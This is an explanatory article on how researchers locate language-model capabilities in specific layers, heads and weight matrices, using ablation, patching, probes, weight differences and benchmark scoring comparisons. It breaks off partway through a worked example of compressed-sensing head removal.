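# Locating capabilities in the layers and weight matrices of transformer language models

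## What it means to locate a capability in a transformer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all current models use the transformer architecture, which processes the text through a series of layers with the same design. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that change during training and stay fixed during use. The same training process teaches a model to write Python, recall capital cities and solve word problems. Nobody assigns these abilities to particular weights, so finding which parts of the network each one depends on takes experiments.

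Research on where a model's capabilities are located is called localisation. It has both scientific and practical motives. An engineer who knew which matrices carry mathematics could train only those, and a developer who knew where a dangerous skill is located might be able to remove it. In this research, a capability is a model's ability on a kind of task, measured in practice by its score on one or more benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). A claim such as "mathematics is in layer 15" therefore depends on an experiment on some part of the network, a score, and a choice about what "in" means.

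### One token's path through a layer

Take the prompt "The Colosseum is in", an example from Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A good model continues with "Rome". The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion weights, the list has 4,096 entries. This running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention block followed by an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), and each block computes an output from the current vector and adds it to that vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the result after layer ℓ as a plain sum:

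$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here h₀ is the vector that represents the token itself. Since each block only adds its output to the sum, an experimenter can delete a block and the model will still run, with one term missing from the sum. Information that an early layer adds also stays available to all later layers unless something cancels it.

At the position of "in", the starting vector holds nothing about the Colosseum. Only the attention block can bring it there, because only the attention block moves information between positions. It consists of attention heads that work in parallel; L16H21, for instance, is head 21 of layer 16. A head multiplies the vector at "in" by its query matrix (Q), and the vectors at "in" and all earlier positions by its key matrix (K) and its value matrix (V). The match between the query at position t and the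 key at position s decides how much of the value at s the head passes on. The output matrix (O) then converts the result back to the width of the residual stream:

$$\mathrm{head}(t) = W_O \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, W_V x_s, \qquad a_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_t)\cdot(W_K x_s)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The softmax function turns the matches into positive shares that add up to one, and d is the number of entries in a query vector, which is 128 in this model. The block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs.

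The MLP block then transforms each position separately, with no view of the others. In most current models it has three matrices, called gate, up and down:

$$\mathrm{mlp}(x) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\left[\sigma(W_{\mathrm{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\mathrm{up}}\,x)\right]$$

Gate and up each expand the 4,096 numbers to 14,336. The function σ leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero, and ⊙ multiplies the two expanded lists entry by entry, so the gate result scales each entry in the up result. Down compresses the product back to 4,096. Both formulas omit a rescaling step before each block. After the last of the 32 layers, one more matrix converts the vector at "in" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and "Rome" should get the highest score.

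In the original transformer design, every attention head has its own query, key and value matrices. In the newer grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head and one value head to save memory, which complicates experiments on single heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 key/value heads, so changing the key weights for one query head also changes them for three others. *Weight Patching* (2026), a study that swaps weights between versions of a model, had to divide the matrices differently for Llama-3.1-8B than for the older Llama-2-13B, where every head has its own keys and values.

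### How the weights divide between attention and MLP

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, gives the dimensions needed to count the weights in one layer. The number of weights in a matrix is its input width times its output width. K and V each have an output width of 1,024 because there are eight key heads of 128 numbers each.

| Matrix | Size | Weights (millions) | Share of the layer |
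|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 | 7.7% |
| K | 4,096 × 1,024 | 4.2 | 1.9% |
| V | 4,096 × 1,024 | 4.2 | 1.9% |
| O | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 | 7.7% |
| Attention block | | 41.9 | 19% |
| gate | 4,096 × 14,336 | 58.7 | 26.9% |
| up | 4,096 × 14,336 | 58.7 | 26.9% |
| down | 14,336 × 4,096 | 58.7 | 26.9% |
| MLP block | | 176.2 | 81% |

Thirty-two such layers contain about 7 billion weights. The remaining billion or so convert tokens to vectors at the start and vectors to token scores at the end.

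The imbalance matters for any comparison of the two blocks. Deleting a layer's MLP block removes more than four times as many weights as deleting its attention block, so greater damage may reflect only the number of weights removed. Matrix size also affects measures of change. The usual measure of total change is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If further training shifts every weight in the layer by the same tiny amount, the norm is 3.7 times as large for the gate matrix as for K, because gate has fourteen times as many entries (the square root of 14 is about 3.7). Dividing by matrix size removes this effect, but the result measures how far the average weight moved rather than how much the matrix changed as a whole.

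The MLP's share of the weights differs from 81% in other models. The smallest model in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) has the same seven matrices per layer, but its attention heads share no weights and its MLP is narrower, so the same arithmetic gives 69%. The parameter counts in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?* (Shao and Wu, 2025) imply roughly 87% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Applying a comparison of attention with MLP from one model family to another therefore requires a new parameter count.

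### Five meanings of "the capability is in layer 15"

Someone who makes this statement may mean that the layer is necessary: without it, the model fails. The test is ablation, which disables a part and measures what performance loses. In the simplest version, zero ablation, the experimenter sets the part's output or weights to zero; other versions substitute an average value. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, measure the importance of a head h for a task T as a difference in accuracy between the intact model M and the model without the head:

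$$\Delta_h T = \mathrm{Acc}_T(M) - \mathrm{Acc}_T(M \setminus \{h\})$$

The same subtraction works for a whole layer. A critical layer is one whose removal alone causes a large drop on a task.

The statement may also mean that the layer is sufficient. In the strict sense, the model must keep the ability when only that layer is active. Bair and colleagues ran a test close to this by keeping the heads they had found necessary for a task and disabling most of the others, and the model did poorly. Most researchers test a milder version with activation patching, which copies an internal activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another to see whether the answer changes. If copying in the output of layer 15 brings back the right answer in a run on a corrupted prompt, the layer is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

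Heimersheim and Nanda point out that necessity and sufficiency in this sense do not imply each other. If a behaviour needs two parts, removing either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either part is enough on its own, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but removing one does not break it. They also warn that restoring a late layer's output can bring back the answer even when the decisive computation happened in earlier layers, because that output already includes their results.

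A third meaning is that the layer is specific to the capability, so removing it harms that capability but not others. Showing this also requires testing tasks that should be unaffected. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, scores a head by the damage to the target family of prompts minus the largest damage to any other family. This rule is strict, but it can only show that a head is specific relative to the tasks tested.

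Locating a capability in a layer can also mean that information related to it can be read from that layer's activations. To test this, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something, such as the right answer or the type of task, from the activations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a good probe proves little. If a probe on a layer predicts whether the model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier layer may have caused both the activations and the refusal.

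Finally, a capability may be located in a layer in the sense that training changed that layer most. Researchers measure this by subtracting the original model's weights from those of the further-trained model, matrix by matrix, and looking for the largest difference. Shao and Wu did this for models with added training in step-by-step reasoning and found that the O matrices had changed most in models with 14 and 32 billion weights. But when they transplanted the O matrices of a 7-billion-weight reasoning model into its counterpart without that training, the counterpart did not notably improve on hard mathematics. The matrices that training changes most are therefore not necessarily the ones that can switch an ability on.

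An invented example shows how much the five can differ. A 32-layer model adds two-digit numbers correctly 90% of the time and answers 65% of other questions correctly. Its makers have since trained it further on worked sums. A researcher runs every test on five of the model's layers. For the restoring test, the researcher blanks out the numbers in the prompt and copies in one layer's output from a run on the original prompt.

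| Layer and its job | Sums right without it | Other questions right without it | Sums right when it alone is restored | Probe reads the sum after it | Relative weight change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: marks where words and numbers begin | 3% | 27% | 1% | no | 1.0 |
| 15: adds the units and works out the carry | 4% | 64% | 6% | no | 1.1 |
| 20: moves the finished sum to the last position, as layer 21 also does | 89% | 65% | 88% | yes | 1.0 |
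| 26: handles punctuation | 90% | 64% | 1% | yes | 0.9 |
| 30: puts the final answer in a box | 89% | 65% | 1% | yes | 3.2 |

Measuring only the damage to sums identifies layer 2, which has no specific role in arithmetic. The restoring test identifies layer 20, which only moves a result and has a backup. A probe succeeds at layer 26 because the sum is still passing through in the residual stream. The weight comparison identifies layer 30, where the extra training taught a format. Only the check against other tasks identifies layer 15, and even that layer performs only part of the capability, because layer 16 has to add the tens before the sum is complete.

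In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Quirke found five heads whose removal damaged calculations with clock times far more than any other family of prompts. Task information could be read from these heads, and restoring the leading head's normal activation at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage. These results would meet most definitions of locating where the model adds times, but copying the head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt did not carry over the instruction to add. The copied activation raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, while an activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34. The head carried something about the prompt as a whole that the task needed.

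*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of localisation methods, rates repeated interventions as the strongest evidence but also the most computationally demanding. It recommends using indicators that take little compute, such as the size of activations, mainly to choose where to intervene. That seems the right way to use weight differences too.

### Base models and post-training

Much of the evidence comes from comparing versions of one model. In pre-training, a network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which does little except continue text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, as Lambert (2025) illustrates in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training that follows pre-training.

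Post-training is all training after pre-training. Instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with good responses, after which it answers the question about France with "Paris". Preference tuning uses comparisons between whole responses to make the better kind more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known form, and it mostly affects style. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, typically in mathematics and code, and training reinforces the successful attempts. Distillation trains one model on the output of another, usually stronger one. The Chinese company DeepSeek used distillation to create the reasoning models that Shao and Wu examined, fine-tuning Qwen models on solutions generated by its own R1 model. Developers combine these methods, and some recent recipes distil ten or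 more specialist models into one.

Fine-tuning, meaning any further training of an existing model, normally leaves the architecture unchanged. Each matrix in the fine-tuned model therefore has a counterpart of the same size in the base model, so researchers can compute a weight difference. They can compare sibling models, which are fine-tuned from the same base, in the same way.

Researchers disagree about how much of a capability post-training creates, and the answer affects what can be learned by comparing a model's weights before and after it. Lambert describes an "elicitation" view, in which the base model already has most of the ability and post-training draws it out. For example, the Allen Institute for AI raised the benchmark average of its small OLMoE model from 35 to 48 by changing little except the post-training. If post-training mainly elicits abilities, the weights that change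 most may have more to do with when the model uses a skill than with the skill itself. Lambert expects this view to hold for light post-training but to fit less well when reinforcement learning uses a large share of the computing budget.

### Benchmarks and the two ways of scoring them

Seven benchmarks recur in localisation studies.

| Benchmark | What it asks for | Usual scoring |
|---|---|---|
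| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects | Likelihood or generation |
| TriviaQA | Short factual answers to trivia questions | Generation |
| HellaSwag | The most plausible ending for a short passage, out of four | Likelihood |
| GSM8K | Answers to grade-school mathematics word problems | Generation |
| MBPP | Short Python programs for simple described tasks | Generation; a program runs tests on the code |
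| HumanEval | Python functions that fit a given description | Generation; a program runs tests on the code |
| IFEval | Responses that obey checkable instructions, such as a minimum word count | Generation |

Most of these tests are now too easy for the strongest models. But localisation studies mostly use smaller open models (Bair and colleagues use models with 1 to 14 billion weights), whose scores still have room to rise or fall.

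Under likelihood scoring, the model writes nothing. The evaluator supplies the question x and each possible answer a in turn, and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the answer's tokens. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, who maintain a widely used program for running benchmarks, give the formula:

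$$\log P(a \mid x) = \sum_{i} \log p(a_i \mid x, a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1})$$

The answer with the highest total counts as the model's choice. Each additional token usually lowers the total, which favours short answers, so evaluators often divide by length. They also have to decide whether a is the full text of an answer or only its letter, which is much easier to predict.

In generation scoring, the model writes out its answer and a program grades the text, for instance by looking for the final number or running the code. This is closer to ordinary use, but it is also harder for the model, which must produce a long run of acceptable tokens and end in a format the grader recognises. A correct solution therefore scores zero if its format is wrong.

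The two methods can give different results for the same model. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that models could often answer multiple-choice questions from popular benchmarks by seeing only the options, and that the ranking of several models changed when they had to write free answers. This complicates localisation, because HellaSwag only requires ranking options, while the mathematics and code tests require whole solutions. A layer that seems to matter for mathematics but not for common sense may actually matter for writing long answers.

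Smaller choices, such as how a prompt presents the answer options, also change scores. Biderman and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on ARC, a benchmark of science questions, and got 50% when the prompt left out the answer options and 72% when it listed them by letter. The same switch lowered Falcon-7B's score from 40% to 26%, about what guessing yields with four options. Because guessing still earns about 25%, such a test limits how much damage researchers can measure. A model that starts at 65% can lose only 40 points before it reaches chance level, whereas a score on GSM8K can fall to zero. Lambert reports that even with an identical set-up, most scores of recent reasoning models vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 points, so a one-point drop after removing a layer may be noise.

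## Removing whole layers to see which abilities fail

The most direct way to test whether a capability depends on a layer is to run the model without that layer. An experimenter disables one layer, lets the residual stream pass that point unchanged, and scores the model on a benchmark, then restores the layer and disables the next one. For the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a full sweep takes 33 evaluations, including one of the intact model. A plot of the drop in score against layer number shows which layers are critical. Each removal takes out about 218 million weights, or 2.7% of the model.

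Such a curve can overstate or understate what a layer normally does. Removing a layer gives every later layer an input unlike those it had in training, so the score may fall because of this mismatch as well as the missing computation. But later layers can also make up for part of the loss, an effect called self-repair, which makes the drop smaller. Layer numbers cause confusion too, because most researchers count from 0 and some count from 1.

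### Why deep layers looked dispensable

Early tests suggested that most layers hardly matter. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that removing the first layer did serious harm, but removing any other layer barely raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

Other researchers used this redundancy to shrink models. ShortGPT, a method by Men and colleagues (2024), removes layers whose output points in nearly the same direction as their input, since such layers seem to change little. Gromov and colleagues (2024) used the similarity between layers to choose a block to delete, then repaired the model with a little fine-tuning. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and reports that models kept over 80% of their accuracy on classification benchmarks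 after losing 20–25% of their layers. Gromov and colleagues suggested that models may tolerate such deletions because pre-training makes poor use of the weights in deep layers, or because the shallow layers play a critical role in storing knowledge.

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, removed each layer in turn from eight GPT-2 and Pythia models, all small by current standards. They also swapped neighbouring layers, which did less harm than deleting one. The altered models kept 72–95% of their original next-token predictions. Middle layers could be removed with the least harm. Removing the first layer ruined every model's predictions, spreading the probabilities over many tokens. Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer extends the step that turns tokens into vectors, so without it all the other layers receive input in the wrong form.

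Lad and colleagues propose, based on these and other measurements, that a transformer works in four stages. In the first stage, detokenisation, early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names, and their attention heads attend mostly to the few preceding tokens. The second stage, feature engineering, builds up meaning. A probe for whether "bank" has the same sense in two sentences works best around the middle of the model. The model is still far from a confident prediction at that depth. Lad and colleagues saw this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to an intermediate residual stream to show which token the model would choose if it stopped there.

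Prediction ensembling, the third stage, begins around the midpoint. MLP neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens become common and are densest at about 85% of the model's depth. In the final stage, residual sharpening, neurons that lower the scores of unsuitable tokens predominate. Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer can belong to several stages, and that individual tokens may be processed differently from the average. The stages apply to any text, and a mathematics problem presumably needs all four, so the scheme does not assign mathematics or code to a particular depth.

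Newer models show similar redundancy on easy tests. In *No Free Swap* (2026), removing layer 0 from GPT-2-Medium lowered mean accuracy on six benchmarks by 18.0%, while removing layer 5 lowered it by 1.6% and left HellaSwag accuracy unchanged. Qwen3-8B kept 80.7% of its accuracy on four benchmarks with five of its 36 layers removed. But all of these benchmarks only require choosing an option or predicting a word.

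### The scoring method changes which layers matter

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much the measured effect of removing a layer depends on the scoring method. They removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored each altered model on MMLU in three ways. The first compares the likelihoods of the answer options. The second scores the likelihood of the answer token by token, as a continuation of the prompt. In the third, the model writes freely until it reaches a final answer.

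Under both kinds of likelihood scoring, removing one of the earliest layers did the most damage, and removing a later one made little difference. Under generation scoring, removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops. The model and the questions were the same, so the difference must come from what each scoring method requires the model to do. The claim that MMLU depends on the early layers is therefore true of these models only under likelihood scoring.

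The same split appears when researchers remove several parts at once. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, deleted eight attention blocks or eight MLP blocks from Mistral-7B-Instruct, with these results:

| Benchmark | Form of the answer | Intact | Without 8 attention blocks | Without 8 MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Choice between options | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.1 |
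| WinoGrande (common sense) | Choice between options | 78.8 | 80.0 | 71.1 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) | Written | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K | Written | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| MBPP | Written | 13.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| HumanEval | Written | 4.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Without the eight MLP blocks, the model lost only three points on MMLU but solved no GSM8K problems. The paper by He and colleagues also gives an example of such failures in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Asked how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May, the model still gave the correct answer, 72, after losing four MLP blocks. After losing eight, it started a sentence about the calculation and then kept repeating "and your".

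Their explanation starts from how a model turns token scores into probabilities. With scores z and a temperature setting T, the probability of token i is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At T = 1, raising a token's score by 1 multiplies its odds by about 2.7. He and colleagues replaced one layer at a time with its pruned version and measured the change in the residual stream, the token scores and the probabilities. The residual stream and the scores kept nearly the same direction, except at the first and last layers, while the probabilities fluctuated widely. A multiple-choice test is insensitive to this because it compares a handful of tokens once. If option B's score leads by 3, a disturbance of 1 leaves it in front. A model generating text has to choose from its whole vocabulary at every step, and each wrong token becomes part of the input for the next.

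In this explanation, the accumulation of errors seems to matter more than the amplified probabilities. The formula never changes the order of the tokens, so amplification can't affect a model that always takes the top token, but accumulated errors can. Suppose a removal changes the top token at 5% of positions, the low end of the range that Lad and colleagues found. If the changes were independent, a 100-token answer would be unchanged only 0.6% of the time. Many changes, such as a synonym, would be harmless, but a wrong digit in a calculation usually isn't.

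Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *TELL-TALE*, searched for layers whose removal improves a model's score on a given task. They got similar results whether they used likelihood scoring or had the model generate answers, which seems to contradict Song and colleagues. However, for MMLU and similar tests, the model generated only one token, the letter of its answer. This requires hardly more of the model than likelihood scoring does, so it doesn't test the difference that Song and colleagues found.

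### Whether the early layers hold knowledge

Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge and retrieval are concentrated in shallow layers, while reasoning relies on deeper ones. The table shows the single-layer results behind this conclusion. Where it gives two figures, the second comes from an alternative likelihood measure.

| Test | Model | Scoring | Where removal hurts | Largest drop (points) |
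|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Llama-3.1-8B | Likelihood | Early layers | 30 or 50 |
| MathQA | Llama-3.1-8B | Likelihood | Early and middle layers | 6 or 8 |
| Key-value retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B | Likelihood | First few layers | 80 |
| Key-value retrieval | LLaMA-1 7B | Likelihood | First two layers; less at 8 and 10 | 60 |
| GSM8K, 1 or 4 examples | Qwen3-8B | Generation | Several layers, including 6, 23 and 35 | Over 50 |
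| GSM8K, step-by-step prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, original and distilled | Generation | Early and middle layers | 60 or more |

All the tests that place abilities in shallow layers use likelihood scoring, and all the tests that show large drops when deeper layers are removed use generation. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the scoring method. MathQA comes closest to separating them because it asks mathematics questions in multiple-choice form. Removing middle layers also lowers its scores, which hints at a real difference between tasks. But even the most damaging removal lowered scores by only 6 to 8 points, which is little evidence for ranking layers.

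The early drops are also poor evidence about knowledge. Removing the first layer leaves the model unable to process its input, so it would fail any test. In key-value retrieval, for example, the prompt lists pairs of keys and values, and the model must find the value for a given key. This task requires no stored knowledge of the world, but like HellaSwag it requires the model to read the prompt, and the two curves look alike, with a steep drop at the start and almost none afterwards.

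A flat curve after the first few layers also does not show that the later layers lack knowledge, because several layers may hold overlapping information, so that removing any one of them has little effect. When He and colleagues removed eight MLP blocks, the model's score on written answers to factual questions fell from 27.9 to 2.0. Part of this drop must come from damage to the model's ability to write, since it also failed at every other task that required writing. Still, its MMLU score of 59.1 would not by itself reveal that it could no longer answer simple factual questions.

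Song and colleagues also compared question answering with and without supporting evidence. With evidence, Llama-3.1-8B kept a higher accuracy after almost every removal, and the benefit was largest for the middle and deep layers. These layers may normally help to recall the facts, which the evidence makes unnecessary. The evidence may also have simply made the questions easier, so that the model could still answer them after losing layers. A better test of the shallow-knowledge claim would compare two sets of questions with the same length and answer format, only one of which required stored facts, and look for layers whose removal lowered accuracy on that set alone.

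### Mathematics fails at particular layers

The results for mathematics are more specific. Song and colleagues removed single layers from Qwen3-8B and found that removing any one of several layers, including 6, 23 and 35, lowered accuracy on GSM8K by more than 50 points. The pattern was similar whether the prompt contained one worked example or four. They describe the region as mid-to-deep, which fits these layers poorly. Layer 6 is only a sixth of the way through the model, and layer 35 is the last of 36. Lad and colleagues found that removing the final layer harms predictions in general. Song and colleagues traced much of the damage at layer 35 to a few attention heads, but a head in the last layer could be necessary for writing any long answer.

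Shrestha and colleagues tested whether such damage is specific to mathematics. They removed one layer at a time from Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and tested mathematics (GSM8K), code (HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval) and summarisation (XSUM). Removing certain layers sharply lowered mathematics and code scores, while summarisation stayed largely stable except where the model could no longer write coherent text. The sensitive layers differed between model families. For example, some early layers of Qwen and some deep layers of Llama were almost unnecessary.

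Shrestha and colleagues also checked whether the failures came from bad writing. They measured repetition in the answers and found that the text stayed largely intact near the layers whose removal made Qwen and Llama lost their mathematical ability. Mistral without layer 24, by contrast, rambled on after a valid answer but kept its score. In one failed solution, a pruned model correctly worked out that Gary had 32 chickens laying six eggs a day each, but it then multiplied 32 by 6 to get 364 and 364 by 7 to get 2,448. Both products were wrong, though the solution was otherwise orderly.

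The strongest evidence comes from a test in which Shrestha and colleagues gave the models 200 small problems, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and checked only the first token of the answer, which was always a single digit. Removing layers near the middle of Llama still caused large drops in performance, and these layers matched the ones that mattered for GSM8K. Errors that build up over a long answer cannot explain this result. It suggests that some middle layers of Llama contribute to arithmetic, although a control with other one-token answers would strengthen the evidence.

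Fine-tuning only partly repairs the damage. After Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from three models, average accuracy on simple arithmetic fell from 72.5% to 29%, and fine-tuning on the original models' own responses raised it only to 51.1%. Even when all the weights were fine-tuned on GSM8K's training problems, Llama recovered from 0.9% to only 51.5%, down from 79.3% before pruning, and Qwen from 2.1% to 65.2%, down from 89.4%. The partial recovery shows that the remaining layers can learn some of what the removed ones did, so a layer that the trained model needs for an ability is not the only place where that ability could have developed.

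Reasoning models, which write long solutions before answering, may be even more fragile. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that removing very few layers could eliminate the benefit of letting a model reason for longer, while performance on knowledge tasks stayed stable. The pruned models fell into loops and checked their own work less often.

Song and colleagues also tested whether distillation moves reasoning to other layers by comparing Llama-3.1-8B with the version that DeepSeek distilled from R1. With step-by-step prompts, both models depended most on their early and middle layers. This conflicts with another of their experiments, which used eight worked examples and in which they described the same base model as sensitive in its middle and deep layers. The distilled version scored higher before any layers were removed and was only slightly more robust to losing deep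 layers. Nepal and colleagues (2025) found that the layers important for mathematics stay the same through post-training.

Song and colleagues also exchanged O matrices between the original and distilled Llama models. Restoring the original matrix in one layer of the distilled model lowered its GSM8K score by up to 6 points, mostly in early and middle layers. The opposite exchange slightly improved the original model in the middle layers. When they replaced progressively more of the distilled model's matrices, accuracy fell by up to 40 points after only the first few replacements. They think this suggests that early layers contain much of what the model learned through distillation. But it may also mean that matrices from two separately trained models work badly together, because the later layers have adapted to the early ones.

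Naim and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on a difficult selection of GSM8K problems from 39% to 59% by deleting its third layer. The best removals for knowledge tests were later in the model: layer 21 for MMLU, and layers 19, 20, 21, 29 and 32 for an easy science test (all counted from 1). Naim and colleagues suggest that some layers harm performance on some tasks. But the gain in mathematics disappeared when the prompt contained eight worked examples. The intact model then scored 60.67%, and no removal improved on that, so the third layer did not stop the model from doing the mathematics. Deleting it may have changed how the model laid out its answers, or made them shorter. Shorter answers would help because the experiment cut off answers after 200 tokens.

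### Code and instruction following

There is much less layer-by-layer evidence on code than on mathematics. The clearest comes from a sweep by Shrestha and colleagues, who sorted the errors in the generated programs by type. Removing layer 23 from Qwen-2.5-7B made unbalanced parentheses much more common. (Song and colleagues' layer 23 is in a different model, with 36 layers instead of 28, so the matching number is a coincidence.) In Mistral, removing some layers produced malformed markers around the code, which can make a correct program fail the test.

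These are syntax failures, and they limit what we can learn from a drop in HumanEval score. One missing parenthesis makes an otherwise correct program fail, so the score can collapse while the model can still work out how to solve the problem. After pruning and fine-tuning, Qwen wrote valid code more often on HumanEval+, but far fewer of its programs worked, so both its syntax and its problem-solving had suffered. The available MBPP results come from removing many layers or blocks together, so we can infer little from them about any single one. The intact Mistral in the table above also scored only 13.8 on MBPP and 4.9 on HumanEval, too low for us to learn much about where its coding ability lies.

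Layer-removal results for instruction following are scarcer still, and none of these studies used IFEval. A drop on IFEval would also be hard to interpret, because a model that repeats itself will break a word limit whether or not it has understood the instruction. A useful experiment would need a second test with equally long answers but no special instructions, just as Shrestha and colleagues used summaries as a comparison for mathematics.

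### Removing a capability without removing a layer

Deleting a layer removes everything it does, including work that many tasks share. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, instead trained small changes to the weights that remove one capability and leave the rest of the model as it was. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method of cheap fine-tuning, which keeps each original matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B:

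$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx$$

The rank r, which was 2 in the main experiments, limits how complicated the change can be, and α sets its scale. For a matrix of 2,048 × 2,048, with 4.2 million weights, the change has only 8,192 trainable numbers. Fu and colleagues added such changes to all seven matrices in every layer of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model with 16 layers. Each training example had a prompt x, a right answer y⁺ and a wrong answer y⁻, and training reduced the gap between them:

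$$L = \log p(y^{+} \mid x) - \log p(y^{-} \mid x)$$

Asked to translate "hello" into French, for instance, the edited model should no longer prefer "bonjour" to a wrong word. Further terms in the training objective kept the changes small, concentrated them in few places, and penalised any effect on ordinary text. The results for six of the 24 capabilities they tested show how much the outcome varied:

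| Capability removed | Accuracy on it, before and after | Perplexity (11.12 before) | Average on varied tasks (0.497 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical computation | 100% → 0% | 11.11 | 0.516 |
| Logical reasoning | 93.9% → 51.5% | 11.29 | 0.460 |
| Common sense | 94.9% → 56.4% | 12.42 | 0.379 |
| World knowledge | 76.3% → 65.8% | 12.36 | 0.454 |
| Instruction following | 66.7% → 54.5% | 11.46 | 0.528 |
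| Language generation | 100% → 77.8% | 50.60 | 0.415 |

Removing mathematics had little effect on other abilities, while removing common sense damaged them and removing language generation badly harmed ordinary text prediction. Fu and colleagues suggest that generation relies on broad, shared mechanisms. They also tried to disable capabilities by adding noise to the ten components that other localisation methods ranked highest. On a task about who receives an object in a sentence, adding noise to the components chosen by one of these methods lowered accuracy by 38 points but raised perplexity from 11.1 to 104. The trained edit lowered accuracy by 43 points and left perplexity at 11.2. Components that matter for a task are evidently used for other things too, and a small change in the right direction can affect the task without disabling the whole component.

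The mathematics result is less impressive than it looks in the table. The questions have short answers and are far easier than those in GSM8K. Fu and colleagues measure accuracy by how often the model assigns the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, so a model with no preference would score about 50%. A model that scores 0% consistently favours the wrong answer, so it must still be able to distinguish the two. Their individual examples include a few such reversals. The instruction-following result is weak for a different reason. Each capability has only 20 to 40 test questions, so the drop from 66.7% to 54.5% amounts to about four answers.

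Fu and colleagues measured the size of the weight change BA in each layer, assuming that layers with larger changes hold more of the capability. The changes peaked in early to middle layers for basic language tasks, in middle to late layers for complex reasoning, and later still for creative and generative tasks. Each peak is the average position of the highest-ranking half of the layers, so it indicates a broad region rather than a single critical layer.

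This ordering broadly agrees with that of Song and colleagues, who also place reasoning deeper than simpler language tasks. The agreement is some evidence that the ordering isn't caused by long answers, which could make deep layers seem important, because Fu and colleagues trained their edits by comparing probabilities instead. Reasoning may therefore depend on later layers for reasons other than the long answers it usually requires. But the two methods measure different things. Deleting an early layer ruins every task, so the layer looks essential for each. Fu and colleagues' training penalises changes that disturb ordinary text, which steers the edits away from such shared layers even if the capability needs them. A large edit shows where training could easily disrupt a capability separately from the rest, and the computation itself may extend over many more layers.

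## Removing attention heads and neurons

Each layer does many jobs, so several researchers remove smaller parts. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, each with about one million query and output weights of its own, or 0.013% of the model. In an MLP block, the smallest part researchers usually remove is a neuron, which is one of the 14,336 entries in the expanded list, along with the weights into and out of it. The model has about 459,000 neurons. Studies have linked small sets of heads and small sets of neurons to particular abilities, but the findings conflict on whether heads or neurons are more specialised.

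### Finding important heads with random removals

The simplest search removes each head in turn, keeps the removal that does the most damage, and repeats to find the next head. Finding five heads in Llama-3.1-8B this way takes about 5,000 evaluations. Bair and colleagues needed only 100 or 200 for this model. They switched off a different random set of heads in each run, then calculated each head's effect from all the scores together. The technique comes from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that reconstructs a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are zero.

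Take a model with six heads, A to F, that scores 80% when intact. An experimenter makes four runs with three heads off in each:

| Run | Heads off | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 80% |
| 2 | A, D, E | 40% |
| 3 | B, D, F | 40% |
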